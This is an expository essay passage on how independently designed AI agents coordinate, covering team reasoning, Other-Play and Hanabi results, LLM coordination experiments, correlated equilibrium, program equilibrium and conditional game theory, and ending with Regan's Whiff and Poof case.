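The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that each agent is asking the wrong question. Instead of "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?", it should ask "What should we do?" The answer to the second question is the joint action with the highest W, and each agent then does its own part in it. This is *team reasoning*. It leaves W as it was and changes the rule for using it. In Hi-Lo, two team reasoners keep right without having to predict each other. (Donald Regan's two-button case, from moral philosophy, has the same structure.)

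Team reasoning has two limits. First, it determines what each agent should do only when one joint action is best. In the original corridor, "both left" and "both right" tie, so it yields only "we should match". Second, the other agents may not take part. Sugden held that an agent has reason to do its part only if it can be confident that the others will do theirs, and Bacharach allowed for members who fail to reason as a team.

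A small calculation shows how much this second limit matters. Suppose each robot reasons as a team member with probability ω, independently of the other, and otherwise keeps left out of habit. If the team's plan is "keep right", both robots keep right with probability ω² and both keep left with probability (1 − ω)², so the expected W is 2ω² + (1 − ω)². The plan "keep left" guarantees a W of 1. Keeping right is therefore better only if ω is above two thirds. At ω = ½ its expected W is 0.75, so good team reasoners should choose the slow pass by keeping left. The better plan thus depends on ω, which is a fact about the robots and not part of W.

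Team reasoning therefore requires agents to coordinate on a way of reasoning instead of on each action. This helps designers because they can agree on a way of reasoning once, before they know which situations their agents will meet.

### Agreeing on a method in advance

Machine-learning researchers study this idea as a problem called *zero-shot coordination*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) by asking what learning rule several designers should agree on if they must build agents separately and those agents will later have to work together in situations nobody has specified. The designers may share the rule but not the behaviour it produces.

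The standard rule at the time was *self-play*, in which a program controls every player during training and improves them together. Self-play is good at maximising W but bad at producing agents that can work with strangers. Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Each self-play training run settles on one of the nine, since 1 is the highest possible score, but separate runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each choose among the nine at random score 1/9, or about 0.11, on average, while two who both choose the tenth score 0.9.

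Here the best plan that both strangers can work out from the description alone is to pull a lever that is not part of any joint action that maximises W. The joint actions that maximise W are therefore poor guides to what each agent should do.

*Other-Play* finds such plans automatically. The designer supplies the situation's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel actions and observations without changing anything that matters. Swapping any two of the nine levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, so each player trains with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. An arbitrary code such as "we always pull the third lever" then earns nothing in training. Hu and colleagues proved that, when labels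 carry no information, neither designer gains by abandoning Other-Play if the other uses it, and that no other pair of learning rules with this property scores higher.

They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and pass on information through a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then compared each agent's score with its training partner and with the other agents from the same method:

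| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All of these agents had the same objective and pursued it almost perfectly with the partner they knew. The self-play agents failed with strangers because each pair had invented its own code. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Agents with both additions also did better with people. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

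Other-Play cannot solve the corridor. Left and right are symmetric there, so every policy scores one half when the partner's labels may be reversed. Other-Play helps only when the situation contains something that the symmetries do not change, like the tenth lever. It also requires the designer to list the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxed this requirement by learning transformations that preserve the expected score of good policies, and using these transformations improved play between separately trained Hanabi agents.

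Two companies might also program the same method differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used 22 versions of the code to train 176 pairs of Other-Play policies on Yokai, a cooperative memory game. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The result covers one game and one base algorithm, and one team wrote all the versions, so it probably understates how far real companies would diverge.

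The problem now looks close to solved for specialised agents in a game with known rules. The best methods score above 24 in Hanabi with separately trained partners. General-purpose language models score much lower.

### Language models as strangers

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report those Hanabi figures in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They also report that the strongest language-model agents score around 15 points when playing with other models, under more lenient scoring and with programmed help. They then built nine small games to find out why. In one, which is nearly the same as the corridor, two agents at opposite ends of a tunnel must swap places through a stretch that fits only one, so one must go first. The researchers took the idea from a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other.

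They analysed another game, Cat and Dog, most closely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal. If Alice and Bob have agreed on what the light means, signalling earns 10. If they haven't, removing the wall still guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, signalling earns 20q − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only if q is above three quarters.

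Many leading models signalled anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, found no real reason to prefer either code but used "light on" for the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean the dog, which it considered the natural reading. The prompts had told both models to aim for a high score with independent partners. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two models tested on all nine games, failed often in seven of them.

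Better reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe strategy, while a much larger model from the same family did not. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information and in about 5% with it. In the rest, it behaved as if it had a consistent sense of the natural code, but it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

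Another of the games is close to Hi-Lo. One lever has the highest payoff, 1.01, and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. When models wrote programs to play the game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the option with the highest payoff in games of this kind. The models would coordinate if they all chose the arrow or all chose the highest payoff.

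Labels can also help agents coordinate. In one small game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly because all of them paired the first letter with the first number. Thomas Schelling called such solutions *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone for reasons outside the payoffs. Their reliability depends on the agents' shared background. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German, so two agents that both use alphabetical order can still end up with opposite codes.

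Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of written principles that independent developers could all put in their agents' prompts. The main one is to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With these principles, the models they tested consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles also made agents too cautious. The agents kept taking the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention with their partners as they played.

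### Conventions that emerge from repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly can sometimes coordinate when strangers cannot. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in 2025 with populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group, yet whole populations came to use a single name.

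The payoffs were the same for every name, so the agents' history and leanings determined which one they chose. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. This suggests that interaction can create a bias that tests on single agents would miss. The researchers also added a minority of agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority overturned the established convention, but the size needed varied widely with the model and the convention being replaced.

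The agents in the experiment had many rounds of feedback with the same group, which agents in zero-shot coordination do not get. A newcomer with the same payoffs but without that history would still have to guess what to do.

### Writing the convention into the objective

One reply is that if the robots need a convention, the designer should add it to W. Suppose W gains a bonus b for each robot that keeps left:

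| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 1 + 2b | b |
| First robot keeps right | b | 1 |

If b is between 0 and 1, "both left" becomes the only maximum, but "both right" is still a Nash equilibrium. The designer has turned the corridor into a game like Hi-Lo. A robot should now keep left if it thinks the other will do so with probability above (1 − b)/2, instead of above one half. With b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. A robot that considers both sides equally likely will then keep left, and so will a team reasoner, but a robot that expects its partner to keep right will still keep right.

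If b is greater than 1, keeping left is best whatever the other robot does. Every robot then knows what to do without predicting anyone, so W passes the guidance test. But W now fails the one-at-a-time test, because a robot that maximises it keeps left even when a visiting robot keeps right, and the two collide. The larger bonus provides guidance by removing the duty to match the other robot, and that duty was the purpose of the norm.

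Either bonus also fails the joint test for the original norm, because the norm permits "both right", which no longer maximises W. Someone also had to choose left. If one party writes W for every robot, that party can choose, and a bonus is a good way to announce the decision. But if the hospital and the courier firm write their robots' objectives separately, they face the corridor problem themselves, because they must pick the same side. If one adds a large bonus for left and the other adds a large bonus for right, their robots will collide every time.

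Once both robots know the convention, the bonus is no longer needed. A robot that is confident its partner will keep left already maximises the original W by keeping left. It had lacked information about its partner, which a rule, their history or a shared signal such as a traffic light could also have provided.

### Is cooperation something to optimise?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, draw a much broader conclusion from the existence of multiple equilibria. They argue that most AI development trains a system against a world that does not respond to it, such as a fixed body of text, a frozen reward model or an unchanging benchmark. Once deployed, the system meets people, institutions and other AI systems that adapt to what it does, so good performance depends on which equilibrium they all reach. Trivedi and colleagues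 define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and they deny that it is a task a single system could learn to solve.

They consider the objection that a capable enough system could predict how everyone will adapt. They answer that large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, that people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and that there are too many possible joint responses to model. They add that even accurate prediction would not make it legitimate for one system to choose the outcome for everybody else.

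The paper reports no new experiments, but the results on shared objectives support part of its argument. An agent that scores 24 with its training partner and 2.5 with a stranger has mastered Hanabi as a task but still cannot cooperate with the stranger. The score depends on both agents, so testing an agent only with its training partner would not have revealed the problem.

The same results count against the stronger claim that optimisation is the wrong tool. Other-Play is ordinary optimisation with a different target, and in Hanabi it raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.5 to 15.3. Hayler and colleagues used an automated search to write a second set of principles, scoring each draft by how well separately written programs played together. For Grok 4.1 Fast, this set worked better than the one they had written by hand. In both cases, optimising for partners the agent had not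 trained with helped. Designers still had to agree on the method, so optimisation did not remove the need for a convention, but it reduced how much they had to agree on.

These experiments leave the part of the argument about adaptation largely untested, because the games have fixed rules and every player has the same goal. In Trivedi and colleagues' examples, such as rival booking systems that fill restaurants with phantom reservations, the parties have different goals and keep changing their strategies in response to one another.

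Their view still needs a global objective. Their appendix needs a function that scores equilibria, which they also call W, to establish that a deployment has tipped society into a worse one. They suggest either the sum of everyone's returns or the return of whoever does worst. These can rank equilibria differently. If one equilibrium gives two parties 10 and 2 and another gives them 5 each, the first is better by the sum but worse by the minimum.

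## Can each agent be given a target that depends on what the others do?

A designer who can't find a suitable W, or whose agents can't act on one, can instead give each agent its conditional target directly. "Keep the same side as the other robot" is a short instruction, and nobody has to score the joint actions to write it. But the designer then has to check that all the agents can meet their targets at once, and each agent has to follow a rule that depends on other agents' actions, which it may not have seen yet.

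### Compliance as a fixed point

Let Tᵢ(a₋ᵢ) be the set of actions that agent i's target allows when the others do a₋ᵢ. For any joint action a, let T(a) be the set of joint actions in which each agent i takes an action from Tᵢ(a₋ᵢ). The joint action a is compliant, meaning that each agent's action is allowed given what the others do, exactly when a belongs to T(a). A joint action with this property is a *fixed point* of T.

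Of the 16 pairs of rules for two robots with two actions each, 12 have one compliant joint action, two have two such actions, and two have none. In those 12 pairs, at least one robot's rule is "always left" or "always right", so the designer can write down that robot's action first and then look up the other's reply. In the remaining four pairs, the action each robot's rule requires depends on what the other robot does.

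If there is one compliant joint action, the designer could assign each robot its part in it. The conditional rule is still worth keeping in case a robot makes a mistake. If a robot that should keep left strays to the right, a partner following the conditional rule will match it and avoid a collision, but a partner told always to keep left will collide with it.

If each robot must match the other, or each must differ from the other, two joint actions comply. These rules are consistent but incomplete, so the designer has to add a convention for choosing between the two actions.

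If there are none, the rules contradict each other, and neither a convention nor better reasoning will help. Suppose a hospital tells its security robot to stay on the same side of the corridor as any visiting robot, and a courier firm tells its robot to stay on the opposite side from any other robot. Each rule is sensible alone, but one robot will break its rule whatever the two do. These are the same two pairs for which no single W exists.

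Giving the agents more possible actions can sometimes remove the contradiction. Suppose two robots each choose a speed between 0 and 1. The first must match the second's speed, and the second must travel at 1 minus the first's speed. Both comply if each travels at ½. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a combination of actions in which every agent complies whenever each agent chooses from a range like this and its target changes continuously with what the others do.

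### Rules that form a hierarchy

Settling one robot's action first also works for larger groups. *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints* (2007) calls a game *hierarchical* if its players can be divided into numbered levels, with level 1 the most important, so that each player's preferences depend only on players at lower-numbered levels. If every agent has exactly one correct reply, working through the levels from level 1 produces exactly one compliant joint action.

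Such a group also has a W that passes the one-at-a-time test. W adds up the points agents earn for meeting their targets, and each agent's points exceed the combined points of everyone at higher-numbered levels. Suppose one robot must always keep left and its partner must match it. Giving the first robot 2 points and its partner 1 produces values of 3, 2, 0 and 1, as in the earlier table for this pair.

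*CP-nets* (2011) represents conditional preferences as a network and shows the same pattern with a dinner menu. A diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish but red with vegetables. The best meal is fish with white wine, followed by fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. More generally, the paper shows that some single ordering satisfies all the preferences if they don't depend on one another in a loop, but such an ordering may not exist if they do.

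The result depends on each agent having a definite preference, so it does not cover norms that give an agent a free choice. Suppose the first robot may keep to either side and the second must match it. Writing the first robot's side first, W would have to satisfy

W(left, left) = W(right, left) < W(right, right) = W(left, right) < W(left, left).

The equalities make the chain impossible, as in the earlier case of a free choice. So the norm "you choose and I'll follow" does not reduce to one objective, even though it contains no loop and the robots can easily obey it.

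### Acting on expectations

The second robot can easily follow the first if it can see what the first does. When both act at the same time, neither can see the other's action, so each needs to base its choice on something it can observe or work out beforehand.

One alternative is to make each agent's target depend on what it expects the others to do. In David Lewis's account of convention, each person prefers to follow a pattern if the others do, and expects that they will because they have followed it before.

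How strong must the belief be? Suppose two agents can each contribute to a shared project. In the table, each pair gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First does not | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each agent does best by matching what the other does. If an agent thinks the other will contribute with probability q, contributing yields 4q on average and holding back yields 3, so contributing is better only if q is above ¾. If both agents think q is 0.9, both contribute, and each sees the other act as it expected. If both think q is 0.5, neither contributes, and each will lower its estimate of q after seeing the other hold back.

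The requirement rises quickly with team size. If a project needs all of its members and each contributes independently with probability q, a member of a team of five should contribute only if q is above about 93%, and a member of a team of ten only if q is above about 97%.

The threshold of ¾ depends on the payoffs, so it can't be derived from the rule "match the other" alone. If holding back were worth 1 instead of 3, matching would still be the best response, but the threshold would fall to ¼. An agent that is unsure what the others will do therefore needs more than a conditional target that only specifies the correct action. The designer also has to specify how serious each mistake is, information that conditional targets seemed to make unnecessary.

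The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri extended conditional preferences to cases where self-interest conflicts with the norm. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and believe that enough others think they should follow it (a *normative expectation*).

The two couriers who can share a map or withhold it illustrate the difference this makes. Withholding gains a courier 1 whatever the other does, so a purely self-interested courier has no reason to share, even if it expects the other to. Now suppose each courier cares about a norm of sharing, so that withholding from one who shares lowers its payoff by φ. It should then share if qφ is greater than 1, where q is the probability that the other will share. With φ = 2, it should share if q is above one half. The norm has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination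 game, in which each courier's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Conditional norms of this kind can collapse. *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) examines a model by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov in which four players each have $50 and the norm is to contribute $25 to a common fund. Contributing $25 costs a player $12.50, net of their share of the benefit. Players feel bound by the norm only if the average contribution in the previous round was $25. If one player cares too little about the norm to bear the cost, the average is no longer $25 and everybody stops contributing.

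Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral norms, which people follow whatever they expect of others. Ross and his co-authors doubt that this contrast is stable in practice, because they suspect very few people would keep following a costly norm if they expected nobody else to.

### Acting on a signal

Agents can also respond to a shared signal they see before acting. The economist Robert Aumann developed this idea in 1974 as *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, knowing its own recommendation, can expect to gain by disobeying it when the others obey theirs.

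Suppose two robots from different firms share a wireless link, and each can send data slowly or fast:

| | Second sends slowly | Second sends fast |
|---|---|---|
| First sends slowly | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First sends fast | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

"Both slow" gives the highest total payoff, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because either robot would gain 1 by speeding up alone. Without a signal, the robots could settle on one sending fast and receiving 7 while the other sends slowly and receives 2. If they randomise independently, each sends slowly with probability ⅔ in equilibrium and receives 4⅔ on average.

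Now let the device choose "both slow", "first slow, second fast" and "first fast, second slow" with probability ⅓ each. There are two conditions to check:

- A robot that receives "fast" knows that the other received "slow". Obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6.
- A robot that receives "slow" knows that the other is equally likely to have received either recommendation. Obeying yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3½.

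Both robots therefore obey, and each receives an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. That is more than they would get by randomising independently, because the device never recommends "fast" to both. Each recommendation must stay private, because a robot that received "slow" would speed up if it could see that the other had received it too.

In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) argues that social norms are better understood as devices of this kind than as Nash equilibria, and calls a norm the *choreographer* of a game. His main example is a traffic light. Without the light, the only Nash equilibrium in some versions of the drivers' game is for both cars to stop. Adding the light creates a larger game in which "go on green and stop on red" is an equilibrium. The light's timing can also reflect information that individual drivers lack, for example by giving the busier road a longer green.

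The signal can be any fact that all the agents observe, so no one has to build a device. In another of his examples, two contestants want the same territory, and each can fight or back down. If the territory is worth 4 and an injury costs 6, contestants who cannot tell their roles apart fight with probability ⅔ and gain ⅔ each on average. If the one that arrived first always fights and the other always backs down, nobody is injured and each gains 2 on average over many contests. Software agents could use a timestamp in the same way, or learn from experience which signals to follow.

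### How W returns with conditions attached

A designer who can choose the signal will want the best one. If p(a) is the probability of drawing joint action a, the designer maximises the average value of W, Σ p(a)W(a), over all the joint actions. The probabilities must not be negative and must sum to 1. In addition, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

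where the sum runs over everything the others might do. This is the obedience condition. The objective and all the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is a *linear programme*, a type that computers can solve efficiently for a game written out in full.

In the wireless example, let W be the sum of the two payoffs. The conditions for a robot that receives "slow" require "both slow" to be at most twice as likely as either outcome in which only one robot is slow. The signal that maximizes W therefore recommends "both slow" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. Each robot then averages 5¼, compared with 5 when the three outcomes are equally likely.

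The designer again has a single global objective, but maximises it by choosing the signals instead of giving it to the robots. If the robots had to obey, the designer could always recommend "both slow" and each would receive 6. The obedience conditions, which are needed because the firms' robots pursue their own payoffs, therefore lower each robot's payoff by ¾. In a common-payoff game they cause no loss, because the joint action with the highest W is already a Nash equilibrium.

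Signals can't rescue contradictory duties. Suppose one robot gets 1 for matching, the other gets 1 for differing, and each gets 0 otherwise. If p(L, R) is the probability that the device recommends left to the matching robot and right to the other, the obedience conditions are

p(L, L) ≥ p(L, R) ≥ p(R, R) ≥ p(R, L) ≥ p(L, L).

All four probabilities must therefore be ¼. Both robots are willing to obey, but each violates its target half the time.

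According to Aumann, rational agents with a common prior (the same initial beliefs about how the world might be) will act as if they were following a correlated equilibrium. But Gintis stresses that a norm stops guiding people's behavior if they disagree fundamentally about their situation. In the wireless example, a robot that receives "slow" should obey only if it thinks there's at most a ⅔ chance that the other received "slow" too. A robot built by a firm with different beliefs about the device might therefore disobey, even if the device works as intended.

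The choreographer must also know at least as much as the agents do. Otherwise, an agent may have private reasons to disobey. Gintis's example is a police officer who receives a reward for reporting a crime but sometimes loses something by reporting, such as a bribe the offender has offered. The officer will report every crime only if the reward plus the strength of the officer's commitment to honesty always exceeds that loss.

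That commitment goes beyond ordinary self-interest, and Lahno (2016) argues more generally in *Norms as Equilibria* that rational choice theory can't fully explain why norms bind or motivate people. The obedience conditions show that following the recommendation is in an agent's interest, but not that the agent *ought* to follow it, so a designer still has to decide whether the recommended actions are the right ones.

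### Acting on the other agent's program

Computer programs have an option that people lack. A program cannot see what another program is about to do, but it may be able to read the code that will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004 to study this. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and returns an action, and the pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. (Donald Regan's co-operative utilitarianism, a moral theory, similarly makes what an agent should do depend on how others are disposed to decide.)

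In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program they call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose both couriers submit CliqueBot to decide whether to share their maps. Both share, and each scores 0. If one courier submits any other program, the other's CliqueBot withholds, and the first courier can then score at most −1, by withholding too. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium, although withholding was the best response to every action in the original game.

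The scheme is fragile. Two programs that behave identically can still differ in a variable name or an extra space, so two firms that write their programs separately would almost never cooperate. Researchers have tried to fix this in two main ways.

One approach is to search for a proof instead of comparing texts. A program that Duclaux and his co-authors call DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it.

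Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. But one can prove from the code alone that if there is a short proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem that tracks proof length shows that the proof of cooperation is short enough for the programs to find.

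The other repair uses simulation. If two programs each simulate the other to see what it will do, the simulations never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its choice. Eventually some simulated program cooperates without running another simulation, and each program above it copies that choice. With ε = 0.05, a program needs 19 nested simulations on average. For the couriers, sharing remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below one half.

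The method can fail with three players because each program must now simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the expected number of simulations keeps growing.

None of these repairs removes the problem of choosing between equilibria. Two programs that always withhold still form an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could secure alone. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists ten open problems about programs that read each other's code, and argues that the outcomes of even single games remain poorly understood. Duclaux and his co-authors have since settled one such problem, about what DupocBot does against a program that cooperates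 unless it finds a proof of defection, and checked their work with proof-verification software.

They also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. Each program gets a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The model reduces to ordinary program equilibrium if the distribution always identifies the other program, and to the original game if the distribution is the same whatever the other program is. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information raised the level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain. It also led to more cooperation in simulated evolution, in which successful programs spread.

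Language models offer a less formal way to read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had also scrambled the other names. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involved chance.

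An imperfect reader learns only the probability that the other will cooperate, so it must again act on expectations. Suppose half of all programs are cooperative and a reader with 88% accuracy errs equally often in both directions. When it judges a program cooperative, it is right 88% of the time. That is enough to contribute in the two-agent project, where the threshold is 75%, but not in the team of five, where each member would need to be about 93% reliable.

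Real opponents may also write code to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten rounds of play, and let each agent see its opponent's code from the previous round before revising its own. Agents told to deceive wrote programs with feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The results show that language models can read strategic code, but they do not show how far rival firms could rely on them to do it. The models date from 2025, and predicting how a program treats a partner that always cooperates is easier than predicting how it will respond to one's own program.

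### Combining conditional preferences into a group function

Wynn Stirling's *conditional game theory* lets one agent's preferences depend on what other agents prefer, and then combines all the preferences into a function for the group. The theory began as a tool for distributed control in robots, according to *Mindshaping and strategic learning*, and researchers later applied it to people.

Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, give the example of an employee whose preferences depend on a manager's. The manager has a single ranking of the possible joint actions. The employee has a separate ranking for each joint action the manager might rank first, and can draw up these rankings without knowing which one will apply.

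The theory scales preferences so that they look like probabilities, with no negative values and a total of 1. It then multiplies them in the way that one multiplies the probability of an event by the probability of a second event given the first. If cᵢ is the joint action that agent i would most like to see, then

u(c₁, …, cₙ) = the product over all i of uᵢ(cᵢ | what the agents who influence i would like to see).

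This function scores combinations of wishes. A second function, W, scores combinations of actions, one for each agent. Its value for a given combination of actions is the total score of all the combinations of wishes in which each agent wishes to take its own action from that combination. An agent's individual payoff for an action is the sum of W over every combination of actions the others might take.

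Stirling and Tummolini's *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making* applies this to two agents who meet at a doorway and face the same choice as the robots in the corridor. If one wants both to keep left and the other wants both to keep right, they disagree about the side but both want to pass safely. The theory can count this as better coordinated than a case where one wants a collision. W therefore measures how well the agents' choices fit together, which may differ from how much they benefit.

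Suppose the first robot in the corridor gives left a weight of 0.45 and right 0.55. The second robot gives left 0.9 if the first favours left, and right 0.6 if the first favours right. If each robot has preferences only about its own side, W is simply the product of the weights:

| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| First robot keeps right | 0.22 | 0.33 |

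"Both left" has the highest W. But the first robot's individual payoff is higher for right (0.55 against 0.45), and the second's is higher for left (0.625 against 0.375). If each followed its own payoffs, they would collide. Stirling and Felin suggest that in such cases the agents should negotiate over joint actions that give each of them, and the group, at least a minimum benefit.

This W also fails to reproduce the first robot's original preference, which was to keep right whatever the second robot did. If the second robot keeps left, W is higher when the first keeps left too, because the second robot's strong preference for matching on the left outweighs the first robot's mild preference for the right. If the first robot gave right a weight of 0.9, W would reproduce both robots' preferences.

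Stirling and Felin prove that multiplying preferences in this way is justified exactly when three conditions hold. Influence must not run in a loop. Raising any preference in the product must never lower the result. And the result must be the same whichever agent one treats as the leader, a condition they call *framing invariance*. They acknowledge that framing invariance would fail for a manager who would never consider the employee's opinion. It would also fail for a robot with a duty to keep right regardless of its partner, so the theory suits agents who accommodate each other better than agents with strict one-way duties.

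### When influence runs in a loop

Many agents influence each other. Ross and Stirling (2025), in *Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine*, cite research suggesting that people coordinate largely by shaping each other's preferences, and less by working out preferences that are already fixed. To model this, Ross and colleagues have the first agent's preferences update the second's, which then update the first's, and so on.

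This process is a *Markov chain*, in which each state depends only on the one before it. If every preference influences every other after enough rounds, the preferences converge to the same final values wherever they started. For instance, suppose each robot gives left a weight of 0.9 if the other favours left and 0.2 if the other favours right. Both weights converge to ⅔, and both robots keep left.

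Ross and his co-authors simulated four players under the $25 contribution norm, with and without occasional episodes of mutual influence. They used seven settings for how strongly influence changed the players' sensitivity to the norm. The players complied between 105 and 194 times without influence and between 147 and 4,653 times with it. The results depend heavily on the settings. The researchers chose these arbitrarily and present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

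Convergence doesn't guarantee that the agents can decide what to do. If each robot in the original corridor gives a weight of 0.9 to matching the other on either side, both end up giving left and right ½ each, so they still can't choose a side. If they give matching a weight of 1, as a strict duty would require, the condition for convergence fails and the outcome depends entirely on where they started.

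If the security robot that must match and the courier's robot that must differ each give their duty a weight of 0.9, their preferences also converge to ½ for each action, even though no joint action satisfies both duties. The group function W also depends on which robot is treated as the follower. Multiplying the security robot's conditional preferences by the courier robot's final ones gives a W of 0.45 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mismatch. Multiplying the courier robot's conditional preferences by the security robot's final ones gives 0.05 for each matching pair and 0.45 for each mismatch.

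*CP-nets* mentions that loops can be removed by merging the variables that depend on each other into one. For the two robots, this would mean ranking their four joint actions as options for a single decision-maker. The hospital and the courier firm would then have to agree on the ranking and hand control of both robots to whoever applied it.

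## Does a group's duty reduce to the duties of its members?

Moral philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which the agents are people rather than designed systems. Utilitarians agree that people should maximise one quantity, the overall good, but disagree about whether to apply this standard to each person's act or to what everyone does together. If a group's duty were only the sum of its members' duties, the two approaches would give the same results.

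### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, showed that they can disagree, using a case with two agents called Whiff and Poof. Each can push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of each outcome:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

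This is the Hi-Lo game that the robots with one-sided sensors faced, with different numbers.

According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative available to the agent would have had better consequences in the circumstances, including what everyone else does. Suppose neither agent pushes. Whiff has acted rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Yet together they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10 by both pushing.

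Act-utilitarianism therefore gives each agent the conditional target of maximising W given what the others do. W passes the one-at-a-time test for these targets by definition, but both agents also meet their targets when neither pushes, which doesn't maximise W. The best joint action always meets every agent's target, because it is an equilibrium when all agents share W. So everyone must act rightly to get the best result, but that isn't sufficient.

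Regan accepts that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but he denies that act-utilitarianism makes this obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

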